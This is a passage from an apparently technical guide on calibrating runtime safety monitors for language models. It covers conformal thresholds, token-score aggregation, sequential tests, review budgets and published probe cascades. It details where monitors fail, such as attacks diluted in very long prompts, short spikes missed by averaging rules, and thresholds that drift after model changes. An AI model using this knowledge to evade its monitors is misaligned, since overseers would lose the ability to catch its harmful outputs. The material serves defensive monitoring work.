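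The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m},$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Take ten inputs, a 10% target and p-values that begin 0.005, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.060, with the rest above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three inputs. A fixed cut-off at $p \le 0.1$ would also flag the fourth.

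Conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent. If the set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new input looks more anomalous than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target on average over calibration sets.

The dependence does invalidate some other methods, such as Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. An operator might use it to look for a coordinated attack. With a large calibration set and three times as many test inputs, a Fisher's test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%. Bates and colleagues give a correction that brings the average rate back to 5%.

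For rare failures, the size of the calibration set is a more serious obstacle. Suppose an operator applies Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target to 10,000 logged requests. For the procedure to flag just one request, that request needs a p-value of at most $0.1/10{,}000 = 0.00001$, which takes 99,999 calibration examples. With only 200 examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 498 requests score above all 200. About 50 normal requests would score that high by chance, so the log would have to contain hundreds of attacks before the procedure could flag any. A fixed cut-off would flag some of the attacks, but with many false alarms.

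### Thresholds that do not transfer

A cut-off that works on one kind of traffic may fail on another. In the published LCF examples for Gemma 2 9B, the cut-off was 5.75 for an email and 7.82 for a coding question. These numbers are not directly comparable because each setting has its own means and covariances, which is another reason not to use a cut-off in a new setting without refitting the detector.

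The same problem arises in sensor monitoring. Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Tesseract-AD*, tested an anomaly detector on ten families of sensor datasets without adjusting it to each one. It did very well on some families, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.984 on one, but worse on those with inconsistent labelling. They attribute the worse results to how the system sets thresholds without labels, rather than to the quality of the underlying model. Speeding up the model's calculations also changed how the threshold behaved, so they recommend validating the speed-up and the threshold together. By the same logic, an operator of a language model should recheck the threshold after changing the system prompt, the numerical precision or the model itself.

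A probe that ranks familiar data well may still issue frequent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used labelled data to train a probe to recognise the moments before a robot fails at a task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. With a cut-off at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images, it still issued an average of 3.32 warnings per normal-image run, partly because each run has many steps at which the score can exceed the cut-off. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of the 100 normal-image runs. Mahato and Ren describe their cut-off as a calibration rule rather than a safety guarantee, because a conformal guarantee may not hold when successive steps are dependent or the data changes.

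If only the mix of known topics changes, the operator can reweight the calibration scores. Let $w_i$ be the share of example $i$'s topic in live traffic divided by its share in the calibration set, and $w(x)$ the same ratio for the new input. The weighted p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s(x)} w_i}{w(x) + \sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 180 general questions and 20 about code, while live traffic is half code. Each general question gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each code question a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The result is about as precise as one from 72 equally weighted examples, because the 20 code questions carry half the total weight. The formula assumes that scores within each topic are distributed the same way in live traffic as in the calibration set. Weighting can't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set.

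An operator can detect many such changes without labels. When bad inputs are rare, the monitor should flag a share of traffic close to its target false-positive rate. If a monitor set to 1% begins to flag 4% of requests, either attacks have become common or normal traffic has changed. Checking a small sample of the flagged inputs will usually show which. A drop in the flag rate is easier to miss, because a monitor that flags almost nothing causes no complaints.

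## Scores that arrive token by token

A monitor that checks every token gives a normal response many chances to trigger a false alarm. If each normal token has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold and tokens are independent, the monitor flags a share

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

of normal responses with $n$ tokens. With $p = 0.1\%$, it flags 10% of 100-token responses, 63% of 1,000-token responses and nearly all 10,000-token responses.

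Token scores in one response often rise and fall together, which usually lowers these figures. But Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that when the dependence is unknown, the share of responses flagged can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$, capped at 1. The false-positive rate per token therefore doesn't determine the rate per response. Assuming independence and lowering $p$ isn't a good solution, because a 1% rate on 1,000-token responses would require $p \approx 0.001\%$, which is far stricter than necessary if the scores are strongly correlated.

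### Calibrating on whole responses

Counting each response as one calibration example solves this problem. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first token above $\tau$ flags a response exactly when its highest token score exceeds $\tau$. The operator can therefore record the highest score in each normal response and apply the conformal rule for single inputs to these maxima. With 200 responses and a 10% target, $\tau$ is the 181st smallest maximum. The maxima already reflect any dependence between tokens, so only the responses have to be exchangeable.

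This greatly reduces the number of calibration examples, since 200 responses of 1,000 tokens count as 200 examples rather than 200,000. Gao ran into this limit when testing a monitor on an agent that operates business software through a browser. The test produced 2,237 scored actions, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent types of safe task. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate was no higher than the target $\alpha$, which requires at least

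$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent examples, or 29 for a 10% target and 59 for a 5% target. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao could not set a threshold for it at either target.

The right unit for calibration may also be larger than a response. If a monitor flags 5% of safe attempts and an agent tries each task ten times, the monitor flags about 40% of safe tasks at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. For this reason, in another test, on prompt injections, Gao calibrated on the highest score from ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but with a target false alarm rate of 5% it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of tasks. Gao calculates that chance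 alone would produce a rate of 18.7% or higher only about 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test tasks probably differed, and calibrating on the right unit does not protect against that.

A response's maximum score also tends to grow with its length. If token scores are independent, a threshold that flags 5% of normal 200-token responses flags 40% of normal 2,000-token responses. A threshold calibrated on a mixture of lengths therefore gives the intended false-positive rate only for that mixture. Separate thresholds for each length aren't practical during generation because the final length isn't known yet. Instead, the monitor can standardise the score at each position, using normal responses that reach that position, and calibrate the threshold on each response's highest standardised score.

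### Brief spikes and slow drifts

A threshold on single tokens is only one way to summarise a sequence. Let $z_t$ be the score of token $t$ in standard deviations from its normal mean. The table applies six rules to two invented eight-token sequences, one with a brief spike, $(0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, and one with a lasting rise, $(0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2)$.

| Rule | Formula | Spike | Lasting rise |
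|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Sliding window of 4 tokens | $\max_t \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3} z_{t-i}$ | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Exponential average, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t = \beta z_t + (1-\beta)E_{t-1}$ | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Softmax-weighted average | $\sum_t e^{z_t} z_t \,/ \sum_t e^{z_t}$ | 4.77 | 1.76 |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM), $k = 0.5$ | $\max_t W_t$, where $W_t = \max(0,\, W_{t-1} + z_t - k)$ | 4.50 | 6.00 |

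The maximum, the softmax-weighted average and this exponential average rank the spike above the lasting rise, while the mean, the sliding window and CUSUM do the opposite. The settings matter as much as the formula, because a sliding window of one token gives the maximum and one as long as the response gives the mean. An exponential average with $\beta = 0.5$ smooths about as much as a three-token window, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to earlier tokens. CUSUM subtracts an allowance $k$ from each score and keeps a running sum of the results, resetting it to zero whenever it would become negative. It needs no window length, but $k$ should be about half the shift that the operator wants to detect.

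Different rules produce scores on different scales, so a fair comparison gives each rule the same false-positive rate for whole responses. The next table assumes 1,000 independent Gaussian token scores and sets that rate to 1%. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| Rule | Catches one token raised by 6 | Catches 200 tokens in a row raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96% | 2% |
| Mean | 2% | 80% |
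| Highest mean among 20 blocks of 50 tokens | 2% | 97% |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.25$ | 2% | 99% |

No rule catches both. Correlated token scores would make the three averaging rules less effective, because neighbouring tokens would partly repeat the same information.

CUSUM can also estimate where an anomaly began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, to catch jailbreaks that add a computer-optimised suffix to a request. The last reset to zero before the alarm marks the suffix's likely start. With the paper's main setting, $k = 0$, a fixed threshold flags long prompts more often because the sum tends to grow with length. For independent normal scores, it averages about 8 after 100 tokens and 25 after 1,000.

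It is less clear whether accumulating scores helps detect hallucinations. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a trained version of CUSUM detected the start of a hallucination within 11–13 tokens, compared with 31 for a linear detector that scores tokens separately, at the same false-alarm rate. These delays exclude missed hallucinations. The paper also cites AUROCs of about 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage and 0.5 for later ones. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) also reports that the first token is easier to detect. If the later tokens carry no signal, including their scores adds only noise. Some of the trained CUSUM's advantage may therefore come from better token scores rather than from adding them up.

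### Very long prompts

The choice of rule matters most when a short attack is buried in a long text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They used only short prompts to train the probes and choose thresholds, then tested the probes on prompts that mostly consisted of computer code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

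| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, softmax-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest weighted mean over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe with 20 heads, sum of each head's maximum | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The two linear probes give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in how they combine the token scores. The probe that used the mean missed nearly every attack, while the one that used an exponential average caught nearly all of them but flagged many more harmless prompts.

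Softmax weights do not fully prevent dilution. If an attack occupies 100 of 900,000 tokens and each gets 150 times the usual weight, the attack still receives only 1.6% of the total weight. Kramár and colleagues' results show that the softmax-weighted probe fired too rarely on long prompts, although they describe it as firing too often. Taking the maximum score has the repeated-testing problem, since a threshold chosen on short prompts is applied to far more tokens in long ones.

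Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3%, with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, but made training 22 times as expensive. An operator can recalibrate an unsupervised score on long normal prompts without labelled attacks. This would control the false alarms that come from taking the maximum score across tokens, though the monitor might then miss more attacks. It would not help much with the mean score, because averaging has already diluted the signal.

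### What carries over from labelled probes

Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, used labels from a guard model to train a probe that scores each token as an 8-billion-parameter model generates it. On one dataset, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. On finished responses, taking the maximum token score gave the best F1 score, although a 20-token window and the average of the three highest scores came within 0.005 of it. The 90th percentile did badly on long responses, as expected when fewer than 10% of the tokens are unsafe.

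Checking every token was unnecessary. Reading every second token changed F1 by less than one point on all three datasets, while reading every fifth lowered it by another 2 to 6 points. With one token in 100, recall fell to 19–27% because many unsafe passages fell between two readings. Any hidden-state score can be read less often in the same way, but the operator must recalibrate after changing the interval because it changes how many chances there are for a false alarm.

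The preference for the maximum may not carry over to unsupervised distances. A probe trained on labels can learn that a rare name or a line of code is harmless, but a distance may be high for both, so its maximum may only pick out the oddest token in the response. Li and Xue also chose their rules and thresholds by comparing the F1 of about 20,000 combinations, and computing F1 requires examples of unsafe responses. Labels mattered for the threshold too. On responses labelled by people, retuning the default threshold raised the probe's F1 from 0.50 to 0.795, compared with about 0.85 for two guard models.

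Li and Xue recommend that a deployed monitor raise an alarm only after 20 readings above the threshold. With one reading every two tokens, the alarm takes at least 39 tokens, so a short harmful response may finish first. The count also accumulates over the whole response, which gives long harmless responses more time to reach 20. Requiring consecutive readings avoids this accumulation but may miss harm that comes in several short passages.

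An operator without labels has to choose a rule based on how long the expected failure lasts, or combine two rules. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) adds maxima to its averages because a single uncertain moment can signal a hallucination in an otherwise confident response. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also combines mean and maximum entropy, after converting them with a calibrated reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, it reports the best results among methods that need only one pass and the model's output probabilities. The same combination would work with distances, but the operator would have to set the threshold on the combined score, because two separate alarms that each flag 1% of normal responses could together flag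 up to 2%.

### Tests that allow a look after every token

Sequential tests avoid repeated false alarms by treating evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each token that the response is bad. If $f_{\text{bad}}$ and $f_{\text{norm}}$ are the densities of the next score given all earlier ones, the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \frac{f_{\text{bad}}(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}{f_{\text{norm}}(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

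For a normal response, the average multiplier is $\int f_{\text{norm}} \times (f_{\text{bad}}/f_{\text{norm}}) = \int f_{\text{bad}} = 1$, so the bets are fair. Wealth of this kind is an example of an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 on normal data, whenever one decides to stop. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

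To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If this happened in more than a share $\alpha$ of normal responses, average wealth at stopping would exceed $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, which is impossible with fair bets. This holds for any number of tokens, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm target can check after every token and raise an alarm when wealth reaches 100.

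Suppose 1% of normal tokens score above a certain threshold, and the gambler bets that 5% of tokens in a bad response do. Each token above the threshold multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5, and every other token multiplies it by $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$. Three high scores among the first eight tokens are enough to raise an alarm. But after 400 tokens without a high score, wealth has fallen so far that raising an alarm would take 14 high scores in a row.

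CUSUM reacts faster to a late change. If it sums the logarithms of the same multipliers, it behaves like a gambler whose wealth is reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These resets add money the gambler didn't win, which breaks Ville's guarantee. With an alarm at a wealth of 100, CUSUM guarantees only that false alarms on independent normal tokens take at least 100 tokens on average. Dividing the initial stake into 1,000 equal parts, one for each possible starting token, keeps Ville's guarantee. After 400 tokens without a high score, this method needs six high scores in a row to raise an alarm.

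Without examples of bad responses, a monitor can bet on small p-values, starting with a wealth of 1 and multiplying it by $\tfrac{1}{2}p^{-1/2}$ at each token. This bet is fair if each p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 regardless of the earlier ones, but p-values from tokens in the same response rarely meet this condition. If a harmless but unusual topic gives every token a p-value of 0.1, wealth grows by a factor of 1.58 per token and passes 100 after 11 tokens. It is safer to compute the highest wealth reached in each normal calibration response and set the threshold from those values, as with any other aggregation rule.

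Methods can also bet on calibration examples instead of tokens. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) does this to certify that a threshold keeps an error rate below a target. Because it limits the size of each bet, certifying a 5% target with 95% confidence takes at least 123 examples, even if none contains an error. Gao's formula requires only 59 for the same target and confidence.

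### How much the history of scores adds

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether a single threshold can compete with a method that analyses the whole sequence. Their CRC monitor (the letters stand for conformal risk control) uses safety scores from a separate verifier model and raises an alarm at the first score below $\lambda$. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of $n$ safe calibration responses that would trigger an alarm, they choose the largest $\lambda$ for which

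$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target false-alarm rate. With 200 safe responses and a 10% target, at most 19 may trigger an alarm. This is the conformal rule from the beginning of the section, applied to each response's lowest safety score.

*E-valuator* (2025) presents the rival method, which estimates the betting ratio from labelled successes and failures, using a separate classifier for each step. One version uses Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$, and another calibrates its threshold on the highest wealth reached in successful responses. The first version exceeded its allowed false-alarm rate on one model at the 5% and 10% targets. This can happen because e-valuator uses an estimated betting ratio, and Ville's inequality is only guaranteed to hold for the true one.

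A summary of the work, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives results for a 20% false-alarm target. The delay is the average share of the response the model had written before a correct alarm.

| Test | Caught: CRC | Caught: e-valuator | Delay: CRC | Delay: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful responses (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
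| Conversations with attackers | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did nearly as well as the sequence method on three of the four tests, but the sequence method caught many more cases in conversations with attackers. The CRC monitor's earlier alarms in those conversations may partly reflect which cases it caught, because the delay excludes missed conversations, which may have turned harmful later.

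These results concern well-trained verifiers, and most of the sequences are reasoning steps or conversation turns rather than tokens. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no verifier, the lowest log-probability the model gave to any of its own tokens in each step. At a 30% false-alarm rate, it caught about half of the incorrect solutions, compared with more than 90% for the verifier. An unsupervised distance can use the same calibration procedure, which needs only safe responses to control false alarms, but calibration can't make up for a weak signal. A weak signal may also gain more than a strong one from combining evidence over time.

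### When the trend carries the information

Two sequences can have the same mean and the same maximum but opposite trends. Entropies of $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ both average 2.5, with slopes of 1 and −1. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) therefore describes each reasoning text by the slope of a fitted line and how well the line fits, along with the average over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter. The slope is

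$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})(H_t-\bar{H})}{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ and bars denote averages. An operator could compute it for a distance in the same way. The slope over a recent window works during generation, whereas the average over the last quarter requires a finished response.

Nikolenko and colleagues studied such patterns in jailbreaks in a 2026 conference paper listed by MCML, a German machine-learning centre. They found that changes in entropy separated jailbreaks from other inputs on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without extra training. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last layer, so a monitor that reads only the model's output probabilities may miss part of it.

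For reasoning, the shape of the entropy curve seems to predict correctness better than the total change does. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the entropy of the model's possible final answers after each step. The total fall barely correlated with correctness ($\rho = -0.06$, $p = 0.31$), and it was slightly smaller for correct answers. Whether entropy fell steadily was a better predictor. Entropy can fall a lot overall but still rise partway through, when a step conflicts with the model's earlier reasoning.

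Results from other settings differ on whether falling entropy is a good sign. *ERR+* (2026) found that token entropy fell more sharply in correct mathematical reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. In models that reason about images, *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) associates success with sustained uncertainty, and hallucinations with sudden rises in uncertainty. These findings need not conflict, because the papers measure different kinds of entropy on different tasks. But as with the hidden score, an operator needs labelled examples to learn which direction is bad.

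Short responses also give noisy slopes. If token scores are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the fitted change over $n$ tokens has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{12/n}$. That is $0.77\sigma$ for 20 tokens and $0.24\sigma$ for 200, so a threshold on the slope should account for response length.

### Control charts for a stream of responses

Factories have a similar problem when they monitor a process over time. A control chart plots successive measurements and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit, traditionally three standard deviations from the mean. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) replaces this limit with a conformal threshold, so the measurements need not be Gaussian. Another version of the chart plots conformal p-values and raises an alarm when one falls below a horizontal line at $\alpha$, which lets an operator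 follow a complicated detector on a single chart.

Matching the usual three-standard-deviation limits requires a false-alarm rate of $\alpha = 0.0027$ per plotted point, and thus at least 370 calibration examples. If each point is a token and tokens are independent, the chart flags 93% of normal 1,000-token responses. Plotting only the highest score in each response reduces this to about one normal response in 370.

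Burger describes $\alpha$ as the long-run false-alarm rate, but with one small calibration set the rate can settle well above or below $\alpha$. A longer chart doesn't reduce this error, because every point uses the same threshold.

The chart also treats each point separately, so it can miss a small but lasting change in traffic. Running CUSUM on the response scores would detect such a change sooner. The operator would have to calibrate it on long runs of normal responses, because its sum carries over from one response to the next.

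## From a threshold to an alert, a review or a refusal

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It runs the detector that Chen and colleagues fitted to Llama 3 8B, which catches 45.7% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-positive rate. The expected numbers of alerts per day are

$$\text{true: } 100 \times 0.457 \approx 46, \qquad \text{false: } 999{,}900 \times 0.05 = 49{,}995.$$

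About one alert in 1,100 is correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 208 people working eight-hour days. A detector that caught all 100 harmful requests at the same false-positive rate would still raise 500 false alerts for each one, so catching more of them hardly helps unless the false-positive rate also falls.

A flagged request is about nine times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but that only raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.09%. Whether a 0.09% chance justifies an action depends on the action's downsides.

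### When a refusal is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of refusing a harmless request and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. Refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and answering has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Refusal is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

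If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the cut-off probability for refusing a request is 1%. The average alert in the example is far below that, so refusing every flagged request would be worse than having no monitor. If each wrongful refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, the refusals and the remaining misses would add up to about 55,400 units a day, compared with 9,900 if the service answered everything. Refusing flagged requests would be better than answering everything only if a miss were more than about 1,100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* responds to alerts only by replacing the answer with a fallback message. At a false-positive rate of 12–16%, that would mean at least 120,000 wrongful refusals a day in this example.

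The rule compares $p$ with a ratio of losses, so $p$ has to match real frequencies. A raw distance doesn't, and a probability from a balanced calibration set does only after its odds are rescaled to live traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, rescaling lowers a probability of 0.9 to about 0.0009, and the service should answer the request.

Costs per request are also easy to confuse with weights on error rates. Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. This seems to make a false alarm ten times as important as a miss. But a rate is an average over all requests of its kind, and harmless requests are far more numerous. With a share $\pi$ of harmful requests, the weights imply

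$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{5/\pi}{50/(1-\pi)} \approx 1{,}000 \quad \text{for } \pi = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

A single missed attack therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm.

### Spending a review budget

An operator whose score is not a probability can set the cut-off by how many requests reviewers have time to check, which requires no labels, base rate or estimate of how much harm each kind of error does. If reviewers can check 500 of every million requests, the monitor flags the highest 0.05% of scores, using a cut-off taken from recent live traffic. If the probability of harm never falls as the score rises, no other way of using the score to choose 500 requests would catch more harmful ones on average.

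However, the queue holds 500 requests whether there were no attacks that day or 5,000, and an attacker can fill it with strange but harmless messages. Reviewers also learn little about what the monitor misses. Even if they read 500 random requests a day as a check, they would find only about one harmful request every 20 days.

A budget also requires scores with few ties. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports on language models that read an agent's messages and rate how suspicious they are out of 10. In one prompt-injection test, 63% of the harmless records received the top rating, so any cut-off that flagged anything would flag at least 63% of them. Hidden-state distances are rarely equal, so they could rank the tied records, though only by how unusual each one is.

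The best monitor for a fixed budget is the one that catches the most cases within it, and it may not have the highest AUROC. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, optimizing its ranking only where false positives are below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of cases it caught at a 10% false-positive target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and the same idea failed at a 5% target, where the share caught fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

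The budget's unit also depends on the action. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested monitors that score each call an agent makes. If an alert sends one call to a reviewer, the 5% alert rate per call determines the workload. If an alert halts the agent, the relevant figure is the share of episodes with at least one alert, which was 59%. That share would have been 69% if alerts were independent, but they clustered in the same episodes.

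### Choosing among several responses

Instead of refusing a request, a monitor can log it, pass it to a stronger classifier or hold it for a person to review. Logging doesn't block anything, but it takes few resources and supplies cases for later review and labelling. A second check by a classifier or person takes compute or a reviewer's time whether or not the request is harmful, so it is worthwhile only when the monitor's result is uncertain enough.

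Keep a wrongful refusal at 1 and a miss at 99, and suppose for simplicity that a second look costs $c$ and is always right. Answering costs $99p$ on average, refusing costs $1-p$, and checking costs $c$. Checking is then the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{c}{99} < p < 1 - c.$$

| Second look (invented costs) | Cost | Answer below | Refuse without checking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier | 0.02 | 0.02% | 98% |
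| Human reviewer | 0.50 | 0.5% | 50% |

A random request, at 0.01%, is not worth checking. The average alert from the unsupervised detector, at 0.09%, justifies a classifier call but not a human review, and certainly not a refusal. A follow-up check that is sometimes wrong is worth less, which narrows both ranges.

Kramár and colleagues use the same two-threshold structure. Their probe clears prompts with low scores, flags prompts with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. This scheme can work with an uncalibrated score if the operator sets each threshold by the share of traffic the next stage can handle.

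The right response may also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three access tiers that reduce blocking for qualifying security professionals. A verified professional is less likely to be an attacker and loses more from a wrongful refusal, and both are reasons to set a higher cut-off for refusing. The programme is an example of a graded response, but its description does not link the blocking to hidden states.

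### Why the error rates of two stages do not simply multiply

The unsupervised detector could screen all traffic and pass its alerts to a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two made independent errors, their combined false-positive rate would be $5\% \times 1\% = 0.05\%$, and the service would have 500 false alerts a day instead of 49,995.

The calculation fails if the same harmless requests confuse both. A question about poisons in a rare language may be far from the reference data and also look dangerous to the classifier. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two false-positive rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two stages' alerts on harmless requests, the combined rate is

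$$\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \rho\sqrt{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}.$$

A correlation of only 0.21 between the false positives of the anomaly score and those of the classifier raises the share of harmless requests flagged by both from 0.05% to 0.5%. The classifier then flags 10% of the harmless requests it receives, although it would flag only 1% if it received all of them.

| Arrangement | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are correct |
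|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 49,995 | 46 | 0.09% |
| Classifier alone | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Both, independent errors | 500 | 43 | 8% |
| Both, correlation of 0.21 | 5,000 | 43 | 0.9% |

With correlated errors, the two-stage system's alerts are no more reliable than those of the classifier alone. The detector still reduces computation by 95%, but more than half of the harmful requests never reach the classifier. The table's count of true alerts assumes that the two stages miss attacks independently. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the pair catches slightly more than 43, because the classifier misses fewer of the attacks that the detector passes on.

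Instead of assuming that the two stages raise false alarms independently, an operator can run both on the same sample of normal traffic and count the requests that both flag. Measuring their agreement on attacks can't replace this check, because two monitors can miss different attacks and still raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

### What developers have published

The most detailed production figures come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model writes. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in shadow mode, where it made decisions without enforcing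 them. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

Their paper compares it with three systems that do not use activations:

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
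| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

If screening an exchange takes compute $c_1$ and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to a classifier that takes $c_2$, the average compute per exchange is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, which read about 10% of traffic. The total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much.

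The gains in refusals and security are less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with an earlier text-based system, for which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a 0.38% increase in refusals and 23.7% more computation. But the 0.38% was measured over 5,000 conversations and the 0.05% over individual queries, and a conversation can contain several queries. In the newer paper, the probe system refuses more traffic than the two-classifier system it replaces. Its lower jailbreak rate rests on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would produce one or no serious jailbreaks about 48% of the time.

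Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen Gemini prompts for cyberattacks. The published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade of the two could improve on Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. An earlier research test, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), found smaller savings, with probe screening matching language-model monitors at a half to a third of the cost.

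OpenAI also filters in two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and the second runs checks that need more compute on the content the classifier selects. They don't mention any use of activations.

All the probes in these reports learned from labelled examples, so none of the production figures are for an unsupervised score. Anthropic's probe forwards about the same share of traffic as an unsupervised detector set to 5% false positives, so the two would cost about the same to run. But at a 5% false positive rate, Chen and colleagues' supervised probe caught 88% to 96% of unsafe responses, while their two unsupervised detectors caught 26% to 72%, depending on the model.

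### Refitting after a model update

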